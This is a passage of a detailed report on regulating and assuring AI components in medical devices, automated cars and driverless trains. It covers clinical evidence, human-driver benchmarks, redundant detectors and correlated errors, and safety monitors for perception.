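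The FDA can limit this drift when it authorises a new kind of device. A De Novo decision creates a category with its own conditions, and later devices can use the first one as their predicate only if they meet those conditions. The conditions for IDx-DR's category include clinical performance testing, which helps explain why later eye-screening systems were also tested in clinical trials. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 on the basis of a pivotal trial, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total.

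Even a different camera can require new evidence. The successor company to IDx adapted its system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a prospective study of the adapted system, held at eight primary care sites in 2023 with FDA input on the design. For changes planned in advance, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device.

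The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA described what it would like an application for a device with a learned component to include. The document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is non-binding and marked "not for implementation". It applies to all three routes and is much more detailed than the Good Machine Learning Practice principles.

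The applicant should describe the device's inputs and outputs, who uses the output, and how much of the work the device does without a person. The applicant should also state which hospitals supplied the data, when they collected it, and how the correct diagnosis was established. The FDA also wants to know whether the test data is independent of the training data, for example because it comes from completely different hospitals, and whether the developers had access to the test data.

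The agency gives the example of photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, which may include a ruler that a doctor placed beside the mole. A network can then learn to associate rulers with cancer. If the test photographs come from the same clinic as the training photographs, they contain rulers too, so the device scores well in the test but fails in a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

The label should give doctors much of the same information, including the number of patients and sites in the study. It should report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and performance by sex, age, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and type of equipment. It should also disclose known weaknesses, such as a rare form of the disease that hardly appeared in the training data.

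The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, almost two years after it appeared. The FDA had put it on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October.

### Clinical evaluation in Europe

The EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, a planned assessment of clinical data that continues for as long as the device is on the market. The data may come from the manufacturer's own studies, published research or an equivalent device. The manufacturer proposes how much evidence the intended use requires and must justify its choice. For most diagnostic software, a notified body then reviews the evaluation.

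Equivalence is harder to claim in Europe than in the United States. The two devices must be so similar in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics that there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. The technical characteristics include the software algorithms, and the manufacturer needs sufficient access to data about the other device, which it will rarely have for a competitor's neural network. But the regulation lets a manufacturer rely on laboratory and performance tests alone if it can justify why clinical data would not be appropriate, so a European certificate doesn't guarantee that anyone tested the device on new patients.

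Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national authorities, divides the evaluation of software into three questions. For an eye-screening device, the manufacturer would show that the target lesions indicate retinopathy, that the software detects them correctly, and that its results are clinically useful for the intended patients. A learned component mainly makes the second and third questions harder to answer.

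In June 2025 the MDCG and the EU's AI Board published non-binding joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how device law and the AI Act apply together. The clinical evaluation stays under device law, and the manufacturer can cover the AI Act's requirements in the same technical file. The guidance sets no minimum sensitivity or number of patients. Its timetable is out of date because it predates the July 2026 amendment of the AI Act.

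Outsiders can't easily check how strict European practice is. Windecker and colleagues note that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices comparable to the FDA's, which is why nearly all surveys of the evidence for authorised devices are American.

### What authorised devices had shown

Windecker and colleagues found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 (56%) of the 903 devices on the FDA's list. The public documents for another 218 devices stated that no such study had been done, and those for the remaining 180 did not mention whether one had.

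About half of the summaries of the 505 studies did not name the study's design. Of the rest, 193 studies looked back at existing data, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. Only 53 of the 903 devices, about 6%, had a study that the documents identified as prospective or randomised. Results by sex were available for 29% of the 505 studies and results by age for 23%. These figures cover only what the FDA published. Manufacturers may have given the agency more information, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device cannot see it.

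In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for registered trials of every AI medical device on the market by December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Of these trials, 23 took place only in the United States, nine reported results for subgroups, and three had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival or serious complications.

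The 2.5% is probably too low, because the team found trials only through links in the FDA's summaries to one American registry and so missed any others. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomised studies in a smaller set of devices. The figure of three also reflects a strict standard, which the IDx-DR trial would not meet because the trial's main outcome was accuracy. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was poor.

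### Missing studies and recalls

If clinical studies catch faults before sale, devices without them should have more recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) tested this by matching 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, 43% of them within a year of clearance. After adjustment for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

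The study did not adjust for whether the product included hardware, which turns out to matter a great deal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the 903 devices and found these recall rates:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
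| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

A scanner with a learned component can also be recalled for a faulty cable or battery, which a clinical study of the component would not prevent. Ren and colleagues built a model that accounts for hardware and many other factors. For a typical radiology device with hardware, it estimates the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. The risk without a study is therefore about a third higher, compared with three times higher in the raw figures, and the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no difference. The gap narrowed partly because the method deliberately pulls weak effects towards zero, so the model doesn't show that studies are useless.

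Ren and colleagues name missing information about studies as a risk factor for recall. They estimate that it multiplies the recall rate by 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. They count this as evidence because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real, a lower threshold than most medical research uses.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Many are corrections, such as software updates, that leave the device in use. A manufacturer can recall a device only for a fault that someone has noticed. Software that misses a few more tumours than it should may never be recalled, particularly if nobody has studied its accuracy.

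Defenders of the current system reply that many of these devices are low risk. The FDA's list includes software that sharpens an image, measures the size of an organ or shortens a scan, and a doctor still looks at the result. Engineers can test such a function on stored scans or on a phantom, an artificial body with known dimensions. A trial with hundreds of patients would add cost and delay but little knowledge.

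This answer is fair for those devices but less convincing for software that sorts scans by urgency, because a patient wrongly placed at the end of the queue may wait hours before a doctor sees the scan. None of these surveys sorts devices by the harm a wrong output could cause, so they can't show how many of the 218 devices without a study needed one. Ren and colleagues list risk class among the factors still to be investigated. Until someone investigates it, the surveys are better evidence of poor public documentation than of unsafe devices.

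### When the claim is no longer narrow

No device on the FDA's list used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist. A chatbot that answers any medical question would be much harder to test in the way described here. The IDx-DR team planned for 149 people with the disease and 682 without it to test a device that answers one question. To measure sensitivity to the same standard for 100 diseases, a developer would need about 14,900 patients with those diseases. Many of the chatbot's answers would also be advice with no single correct version to compare it with.

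*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) examines an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA asked for ideas. The agency is considering a procedure modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first undergo standardised tests of its knowledge, reasoning and safety. Its developer would then confirm the results clinically, for instance by running the device in the background of a clinic, where its answers do not affect care, or by having clinicians judge its answers. The discussion paper is not guidance, and it leaves open how many patients the clinical confirmation would need.

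The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has had a similar option for other devices and has been reluctant to use it. She also finds that the paper doesn't explain how a developer should specify what a generative device must do, even though the acceptance criteria depend on that specification.

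## Comparison with human drivers and existing railways

An applicant who can't prove how safe a system is in absolute terms may still be able to show that it is no worse than something people already accept. The FDA's substantial equivalence test works this way, with an older device as the reference system. For cars and trains, the reference is usually a human driver. The argument has three premises:

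1. The reference is acceptably safe.
2. The new system is at least as safe as the reference.
3. The comparison was made under the conditions in which the new system will work.

Even if all three are true, the conclusion follows only if people will accept the same risk from a machine as from a person, and many will not. In comments to NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) cited a survey in which 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted less strict ones.

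Differences between the conditions in which automated cars and people drive are easy to overlook. Suppose people crash once per million miles in dry daylight and five times per million miles on wet nights, and do a fifth of their driving on wet nights. Their average is 1.8 crashes per million miles. An automated car that drives only in dry daylight and crashes 1.5 times per million miles has a lower rate than that average, but its rate is 50% higher than people's in the same conditions. The same problem affects comparisons of real crash records, such as Waymo's.

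### The competent and careful driver

The average driver is also a questionable reference because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The UN rules for self-driving vehicles, adopted in June 2026, instead require the vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. But official statistics combine careful and careless drivers, so they don't give a separate accident rate for competent and careful ones.

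Manufacturers therefore need another way to apply the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a register of vehicle rules, summarises draft wording for the UN's non-binding guidance. The draft treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. They can compare the vehicle with a reference driver, use behavioural criteria, or combine the two. The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

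UN Regulation No 157, an earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, contains two reference drivers defined by equations, for judging whether a human could have prevented a collision. In one model, the driver reacts when a vehicle in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds. If this modelled driver would have avoided the collision, the automated car should avoid it too.

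Behaviour-based criteria describe what a good driver does. The British government proposes this approach in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains ten draft principles, including that a vehicle should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to be accepted for training as a driving examiner.

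The British government considered a numerical target but did not propose one. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, local collision records are not always reliable, and the results would arrive only after the minister had decided whether to authorise the vehicle.

The government reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. But good behaviour on a test drive is much weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A learner driver who stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly recognise the next one, whereas a learned component might drive for an hour without a mistake and then fail to detect someone on crutches.

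### How the reaction time changes the verdict

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 108 km/h when a lorry doing 36 km/h pulls into its lane 58 metres ahead. The gap closes at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. The car takes 1.4 seconds to start braking and then brakes as hard as the modelled driver. It uses up 28 metres of the gap before braking and would need another 32 to slow to the lorry's speed. That makes 60 metres in total, so the car hits the lorry at a relative speed of about 21 km/h.

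| Driver | Delay before braking | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled driver | 1.15 s | 55 m | Avoids the lorry |
| Automated car | 1.4 s | 60 m | Hits it at 21 km/h |
| Slower reference driver | 1.5 s | 62 m | Hits it at 29 km/h |

The automated car fails against the modelled driver, who would have avoided the lorry with almost 3 metres to spare. It passes against a reference driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, because that driver would have hit the lorry harder than the car did. The European Commission uses the same reaction time in its rule for automated vehicles turning into a road, so 1.5 seconds is not an extreme choice. Whether the car is judged safe enough therefore depends on a difference of 0.35 seconds in the reference driver's reaction time, which nobody can observe in the car itself.

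*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compares both models from Regulation No 157 with real drivers. It uses 38 near-crashes recorded in an American study of volunteers' everyday driving. In each, another vehicle cut in and the driver braked in time. The researchers simulated each event without the driver's braking and let each model take over.

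The model with the fixed delay braked in 34 of the 38 events, later than the person in 27 of them, and crashed in three. Its delay is 1.15 seconds however quickly the other vehicle moves across, whereas people's reactions depend on the urgency. The other model, which is designed to anticipate danger, never crashed, but it braked earlier than the person in 28 events and once reacted to a vehicle two lanes away.

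Both errors matter for approval. If a model is too slow, regulators excuse an automated car for crashes that people avoid. If it is too cautious, they can classify a crash as preventable when no real driver could have prevented it, which makes the standard stricter than lawmakers intended. The sample is small and covers only cut-ins, and two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, so it can't show exactly how a competent and careful driver would brake. However, the volunteers were probably not unusually careful, which makes the slow model's three crashes harder to defend.

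### The demand for measurable criteria

Consumer Reports accepts comparison with a human driver as a general concept but considers it insufficient "without objective evaluation criteria". A manufacturer needs such criteria to certify its vehicle, and NHTSA needs them to check the claim if questions about it arise later.

The draft UN guidance, by contrast, does not presume that any one approach is best, according to GlobalAutoRegs, because the right choice depends on the manufacturer's safety concept and the structure of its argument. This flexibility is sensible while the available driver models are as poor as Olleja and colleagues found. But the guidance does not specify how good a result has to be, and a manufacturer can choose the method that makes its vehicle look best. A European approval authority can challenge that choice before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers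 certify their own vehicles and nobody is required to challenge the choice, so Consumer Reports' objection is stronger there.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes similar doubts among members of the public in six British workshops. Participants found "careful and competent" ambiguous and often assumed that such a driver would have avoided the accident being discussed. The researchers recommended concrete, more measurable criteria. If regulators don't provide them, people may expect vehicles that never crash, while manufacturers design to a much lower standard.

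### Globally at least equivalent

Two French decrees, one for interoperable railways and one for local lines, require that no change make the railway as a whole less safe. This principle is also known as *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent", or GAME). EPSF explains that when an applicant estimates risks explicitly, each hazard has its own limit. This restricts the use of an improvement in one place to make up for a deterioration in another, which the word "globally" seems to allow.

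GAME sets the goal, and comparison with a similar system is one of the three ways to demonstrate it under Regulation 402/2013. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, set out the regulation's four conditions for a reference system:

- It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
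- It works under similar operational conditions.
- It works in a similar environment.

Driverless metros fail the last two because their tracks are closed off. A metro's good record shows that a computer can drive a train safely when there is almost nothing to hit. The mining company Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains run in the open, but through desert, and don't need obstacle detection either.

Tagiew and Balaji, of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, argue that a human train driver can legally be the reference. The regulation requires the new system's functions and interfaces to be similar to the driver's, not identical. They report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye. Radar has no human counterpart, so an applicant who adds it would probably need another reference or principle for that part of the argument, even if the radar makes the train safer.

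### How many collisions a train driver prevents

Using human drivers as a reference requires knowing how well they perform, and estimates vary widely. Thomas and Conrad describe a simple approach that assumes one error per 1,000 hours (10⁻³ per hour), which would set a fairly demanding target for a machine. They contrast this with *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that drivers avoid only about 28% of collisions with obstacles in good visibility and 12% in all conditions.

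The two figures measure different things, so both could be true. In German field experiments cited by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers typically noticed a person on the track from 240 metres away in daylight. A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs nearly 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so a driver who reacts at once and makes no error can still hit the person.

Lahneche and colleagues had to estimate how often obstacles appear, because railways record collisions but rarely near misses. They assumed that a driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve, so that every obstacle there leads to a recorded collision. They then compared 611 accidents in one European region with the conditions in which trains ran:

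| Conditions | Share of train running | Share of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight and straight track | 41.55% | 33.72% |
| Night, a curve or both | 58.45% | 66.28% |

Good visibility accounts for 41.55% of running and 33.72% of accidents, a ratio of 33.72 ÷ 41.55 = 0.81. The same ratio for poor visibility is 66.28 ÷ 58.45 = 1.13. If obstacles are equally common in both, drivers must have prevented about 28% (1 − 0.81 ÷ 1.13) of the accidents that would otherwise have happened in good visibility. The stated interval is 16% to 40%.

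That interval covers only chance variation in the accident data, and the assumptions matter more. If drivers also avoid 20% of collisions in poor visibility, the figure for good visibility rises to 43%. They may well do so, because the study counted track with a radius of up to 10 kilometres as curved, and drivers can see a long way around such gentle bends. But if obstacles are 1.4 times as common at night and in curves, the same data would mean that drivers prevent no collisions. Wild animals, many of which are most active after dark, were among the most frequent obstacles. The study also doesn't count the benefit of braking that reduces the speed of a collision without preventing it. Four of its six authors work for Futurail, a company developing driverless trains, which would benefit from a low human benchmark.

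The 28% is therefore a rough estimate, but it makes 10⁻³ errors per hour hard to use as a measure of how many collisions a driver prevents. An automated train should also not pass merely because it has no more collisions than a human driver. Suppose a train can stop in time for only 30 of every 100 obstacles, even with perfect detection. A detector that misses one obstacle in ten would still avoid 27 collisions, so the total would rise only from 70 to 73. That is a small difference in the accident records, although the detector misses ten times as many obstacles as the safe.trAIn project would allow. Comparing how reliably driver and machine detect the same object at the same distance would reveal the problem much sooner.

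The German project ATO-Sense began to collect such data by putting 43 qualified drivers in two train simulators. They sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track, and the project recorded 711 reactions. Tagiew and Balaji note that the published results omit the number of cubes the drivers missed, which an applicant needs for a comparison with a 1% miss rate. The drivers also met a cube every few minutes and knew that cubes would appear, whereas a driver in regular service may go months without seeing an obstacle.

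Train drivers do more than detect objects. *Beyond object identification*, a study of how train drivers judge the risk of a collision, assumes that they also interpret what they see and anticipate what may happen next. For example, a driver might sound the horn at teenagers playing beside the line before any of them steps onto it. A machine that matched the driver only at detecting objects on the track would not provide that protection.

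### What an average hides

A new system can be safer on average and still fail in ways that people don't. The British consultation acknowledges that automated vehicles may introduce different risks. Developers could easily miss these if they took all their test scenarios from human accidents, which rarely involve situations that people handle well. An attentive driver can recognise a person in a carnival costume, so few accident reports would mention one, but a detector's training data might include nothing similar.

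An average can also improve while some people become less safe. Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year in a city, and that after automated cars are introduced the figures are 50 and 30. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80, but pedestrians, who did not choose to use the new cars, face 50% more risk. Fairness in the distribution of risk was among the issues raised when the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on a safety standard. The draft British principles would require vehicles to avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk" to a group of road users. This would probably rule out the example above but could allow smaller shifts. The existing EU rules are stricter because they do not allow a higher risk than manual driving in any safety-relevant scenario.

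Finally, human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, while thousands of automated cars may run the same learned component. Suppose a city's drivers cause ten serious crashes a year. An automated fleet replaces them and normally causes none, but each year there is a 1% chance that a software update introduces a fault that causes 1,000 serious crashes before anyone can stop the cars. Both the drivers and the fleet average ten serious crashes a year in the long run. Yet the fleet has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and it would then appear far safer than the drivers it replaced.

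## Safeguards around the learned component

If a learned component isn't reliable enough, the developer can have other parts of the system correct its errors. Thomas and Conrad consider this necessary for most safety-critical uses, because a learned component alone can reach only the lower safety integrity levels (SILs). This makes the component's target easier to meet, but the developer also has to show that the other parts work and don't fail in the same situations as the component.

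### A conventional checker

A checker is an ordinary program that can overrule the learned component. The component proposes an action, and the checker allows the action only if it satisfies rules that engineers wrote and can verify in full. Suppose a learned component chooses the speed of a train that brakes at 1 m/s², and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) shows 200 metres of empty track. If we ignore the delay before braking, a train travelling at 72 km/h needs 200 metres to stop, so the checker rejects any higher speed.

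*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), India's unchanged adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers this design and two difficulties with it. If the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the checker and the learned component adds nothing. On a line built for 100 km/h, the train in the example would rarely exceed 72 km/h. The checker also has to step in while the train can still reach a safe state, which means acting early because a heavy vehicle doesn't respond at once.

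A checker can enforce only rules that engineers can define. It can compare a speed with a distance, but it can't confirm that the shape 150 metres ahead is a bush and not a child. If a conventional program could do that, the learned component would be unnecessary. Checkers are therefore much more useful for components that choose actions than for components that interpret images.

### Two detectors and a shared cause

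For images, the usual safeguard is a second detector. If two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help …?*, examine correlated errors. If each detector has miss rate p and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p), where r is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the detectors always miss the same obstacles.

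| Correlation between errors | Obstacles that both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.11%, or about 1 in 900 |
| 0.3 | 0.31%, or about 1 in 330 |
| 0.6 | 0.60%, or about 1 in 170 |
| 1 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate, and one ordinary shared cause can produce a much higher correlation. Suppose 1% of encounters with obstacles happen in dense fog, where each detector misses half of them. To miss 1% overall, each detector must miss about 0.5% in clear air. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25% of all obstacles because of fog alone. That is 25 times the figure for independent errors and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.

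Adding a third detector of the same quality would only halve the miss rate, to about 0.125%. If the train doesn't run in dense fog, the original two detectors together miss about 1 obstacle in 39,000. Recognising and avoiding the shared cause can therefore reduce misses much more than adding another channel.

### How often separately trained models fail together

Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to classify small images such as handwritten characters. Even when the networks differed in training data, design and starting weights, their errors had a correlation close to 0.6. At a miss rate of 1%, a second detector with that correlation would remove only 40% of the misses. Feeding the networks different simulated sensor views lowered the correlation, but not nearly enough. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but also made the individual networks worse.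 These were toy tasks, so the 0.6 correlation may not apply to a train's detectors.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used a more realistic task, detecting objects in a driving simulator. Two detectors from the same family were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, counting false detections as well as misses. Given their individual error rates, that figure would have been about 4% if their errors were independent. Two detectors with different designs were both wrong on 7.8%, compared with about 3% for independent errors. These results imply correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.3, so using different designs made the errors much less correlated but not independent.

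When the models' outputs differ, the system needs a voting rule. The table is for a hypothetical system with three independent detectors, each of which misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes.

| The train brakes if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports an obstacle | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| At least two report one | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three report one | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

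Majority voting looks like the best compromise, but its most obvious weakness is that models can share errors. In an extreme case from outside these sectors, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it with the same wrong answer. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

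Voting can still remove faults that only one version has. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. The agents' versions were ordinary programs, not learned components, and 48 of them passed an entry test. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Many versions had the same geometry mistake. Groups of three with a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single version.

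More than half of that average of 387 came from one program that failed over 10,000 times, and two sound versions could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a majority of their members had the same fault. An average improvement from voting is therefore weak evidence about shared errors, which matter most for safety.

### Different sensors and plausibility checks

Detectors that use different physical principles should share fewer errors. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different sensor principles can reduce common influences on performance, not eliminate them. One such influence it describes is the length of a truck, which can make the truck hard to track.

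The sensors may also share a computer. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it. A train at 72 km/h covers 10 metres in half a second, so a half-second delay makes an obstacle appear 10 metres further away than it is. If the same delay affects the camera and the lidar, their data agree, and comparing them does not reveal the delay.

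TR 5469 lists further ways to make versions differ, such as separate teams, labelling rules, training data and hardware. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause of failure. Simulation is weak evidence of this, because it can reveal only the causes that the simulator's programmers included.

Plausibility checks compare a detector's output with information from another source, such as a map, satellite positioning or the distance the wheels have travelled. If the map shows a signal at the 12-kilometre point and the camera finds none there, the train can slow down. These checks work well for objects whose locations are known, but they do little for the most serious obstacle, a person on the track, because nobody can map in advance where a person will step onto it.

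### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check whether an input resembles the data that the component learned from, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes such a monitor in an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians, where it stops the car from braking for objects that the detector mistakes for people. In the paper's simulated tests, the monitor rejected all the basic geometric shapes.

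A detector may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and miss a person in an ordinary one, often without signalling any uncertainty. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict missed people directly. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects an image if the two don't match. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor raised the share of people detected in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%.

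That is a large gain, but the detector still missed about one person in six in images that the monitor had accepted. With a camera that takes 25 images a second, the monitor would also raise more than one false alarm per second, which is far too many for a train. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, a monitor that judged each image separately could raise at most one in 90 million images. A practical system would have to combine evidence from many images, which takes time that a train approaching an obstacle may not have.

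### Where the system goes when in doubt

A checker or monitor needs a safe state to switch to, which for a train is usually a stop. Stopping requires no further decisions from the component in doubt, because the train can't leave its track and the signalling normally keeps other trains out of the section where it stands.

There are exceptions, such as a fire beside the line, which is why the train in EPSF's example accelerates when it detects smoke. A tunnel or a high bridge is also a bad place to stop, and hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. Frequent stops are also a problem. If each train had one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would make about 14 unnecessary stops a day.

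A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't simply stop, because the vehicle behind may hit it. It has to find a gap, change lanes and reach the hard shoulder, and it needs working perception throughout. Engineers call a system that can keep operating after a failure fail-operational, as opposed to fail-safe. The second channel is much harder to build for such a system, because it must be able to drive the car for a short time, not just brake.

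In medicine, the appropriate safeguard depends on the device. Eye-screening software can reject a blurred photograph and refer the patient to a specialist, which is safe if the appointment comes soon. But if a learned component controls an insulin pump, switching the pump off leaves the patient without insulin, so the pump needs a simpler program that can take over.

None of these fallbacks helps with an undetected error. If both detectors miss a person and the monitor accepts the image, nothing triggers a stop.

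### safe.trAIn's architecture and five pillars

The safe.trAIn project combined most of these safeguards in its design. Zeller describes an architecture that uses lidar and camera data and has three object detectors, two learned and one conventional. A track detector finds the rails, and satellite positioning and a map locate the train. A fusion step combines the results, and another module determines whether an object is an obstacle. Monitors check both the individual parts and the whole system.

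The conventional detector is especially valuable because it shares no training data with the other two. It can report an object without identifying it. But it still depends on the sensors, and the fusion step can discard a correct report if the learned detectors' outputs conflict with it.

The project's safety argument has five pillars:

1. **Processes** adapted to learned perception, covering everything in development that affects whether the system behaves correctly.
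2. **Redundancy** in the architecture, to bring the rate of missed obstacles down to the project's 1% objective.
3. **Understanding** of why the system gives its answers, as far as this is possible.
4. **Testing** with real and simulated data.
5. **Monitoring** during operation, including the detection of unfamiliar objects.

For the third pillar, the team examined which parts of an image influenced a network and whether the network had learned particular concepts. In one test, "human on the rails" and "vehicle on the rails" had identical scores for the obstacle category, which the team took as a sign that the network was responding to something common to both scenes. If it was responding to the surroundings, it might not recognise a person in a different setting. A test that only counted correct answers could easily have missed this. But Zeller acknowledges that nobody can explain the complete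 system from end to end, and that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting the concept tests' scores.

For the fifth pillar, the project used a program called PROWL. It stores typical features of every kind of object in the operational design domain (ODD) and flags anything that matches none of them. In Zeller's examples, it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box. However, Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project still needed reliable detection of unfamiliar situations. The project also did not address how to show that the detector's uncertainty was under control.

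According to Zeller, the pillars can compensate for one another's weaknesses. As with two detectors, this works only if the weaknesses don't coincide. If nobody on the team thinks of wheelchair users, the training data, the tests and the list of concepts to check will all omit them. Three pillars then fail for the same reason, leaving only the conventional detector and the monitor to detect a person in a wheelchair.

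### How standards grade the role of AI

TR 5469 gives engineers a way to describe how much a safety function depends on AI. Its example scheme has six usage levels. The railway examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Level | Role of the AI | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | Obstacle detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | Diagnosis of a dirty camera |
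| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that helps write the braking program |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | Tool that helps write a diagnostic program |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Speed planner that affects how often train protection intervenes |
| D | Outside it and separated so that it has no effect | Passenger information |

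A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One component can contain several classes. For example, the code library that runs a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

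At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no known solution for class III technology. At level D, existing safety standards are enough whatever the class, and the AI may continue learning in service. Architecture therefore matters, because a developer who can separate a component completely from the safety function avoids most of the problem. This is rarely possible for an obstacle detector, whose purpose is to make the train brake.

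Level C can be misleading. If train protection fails once in 10,000 interventions and a learned speed planner needs one intervention a year, the two fail together about once in 10,000 years. With a worse planner that needs 100 interventions a year, they fail together about once in 100 years, even though the protection system is the same.

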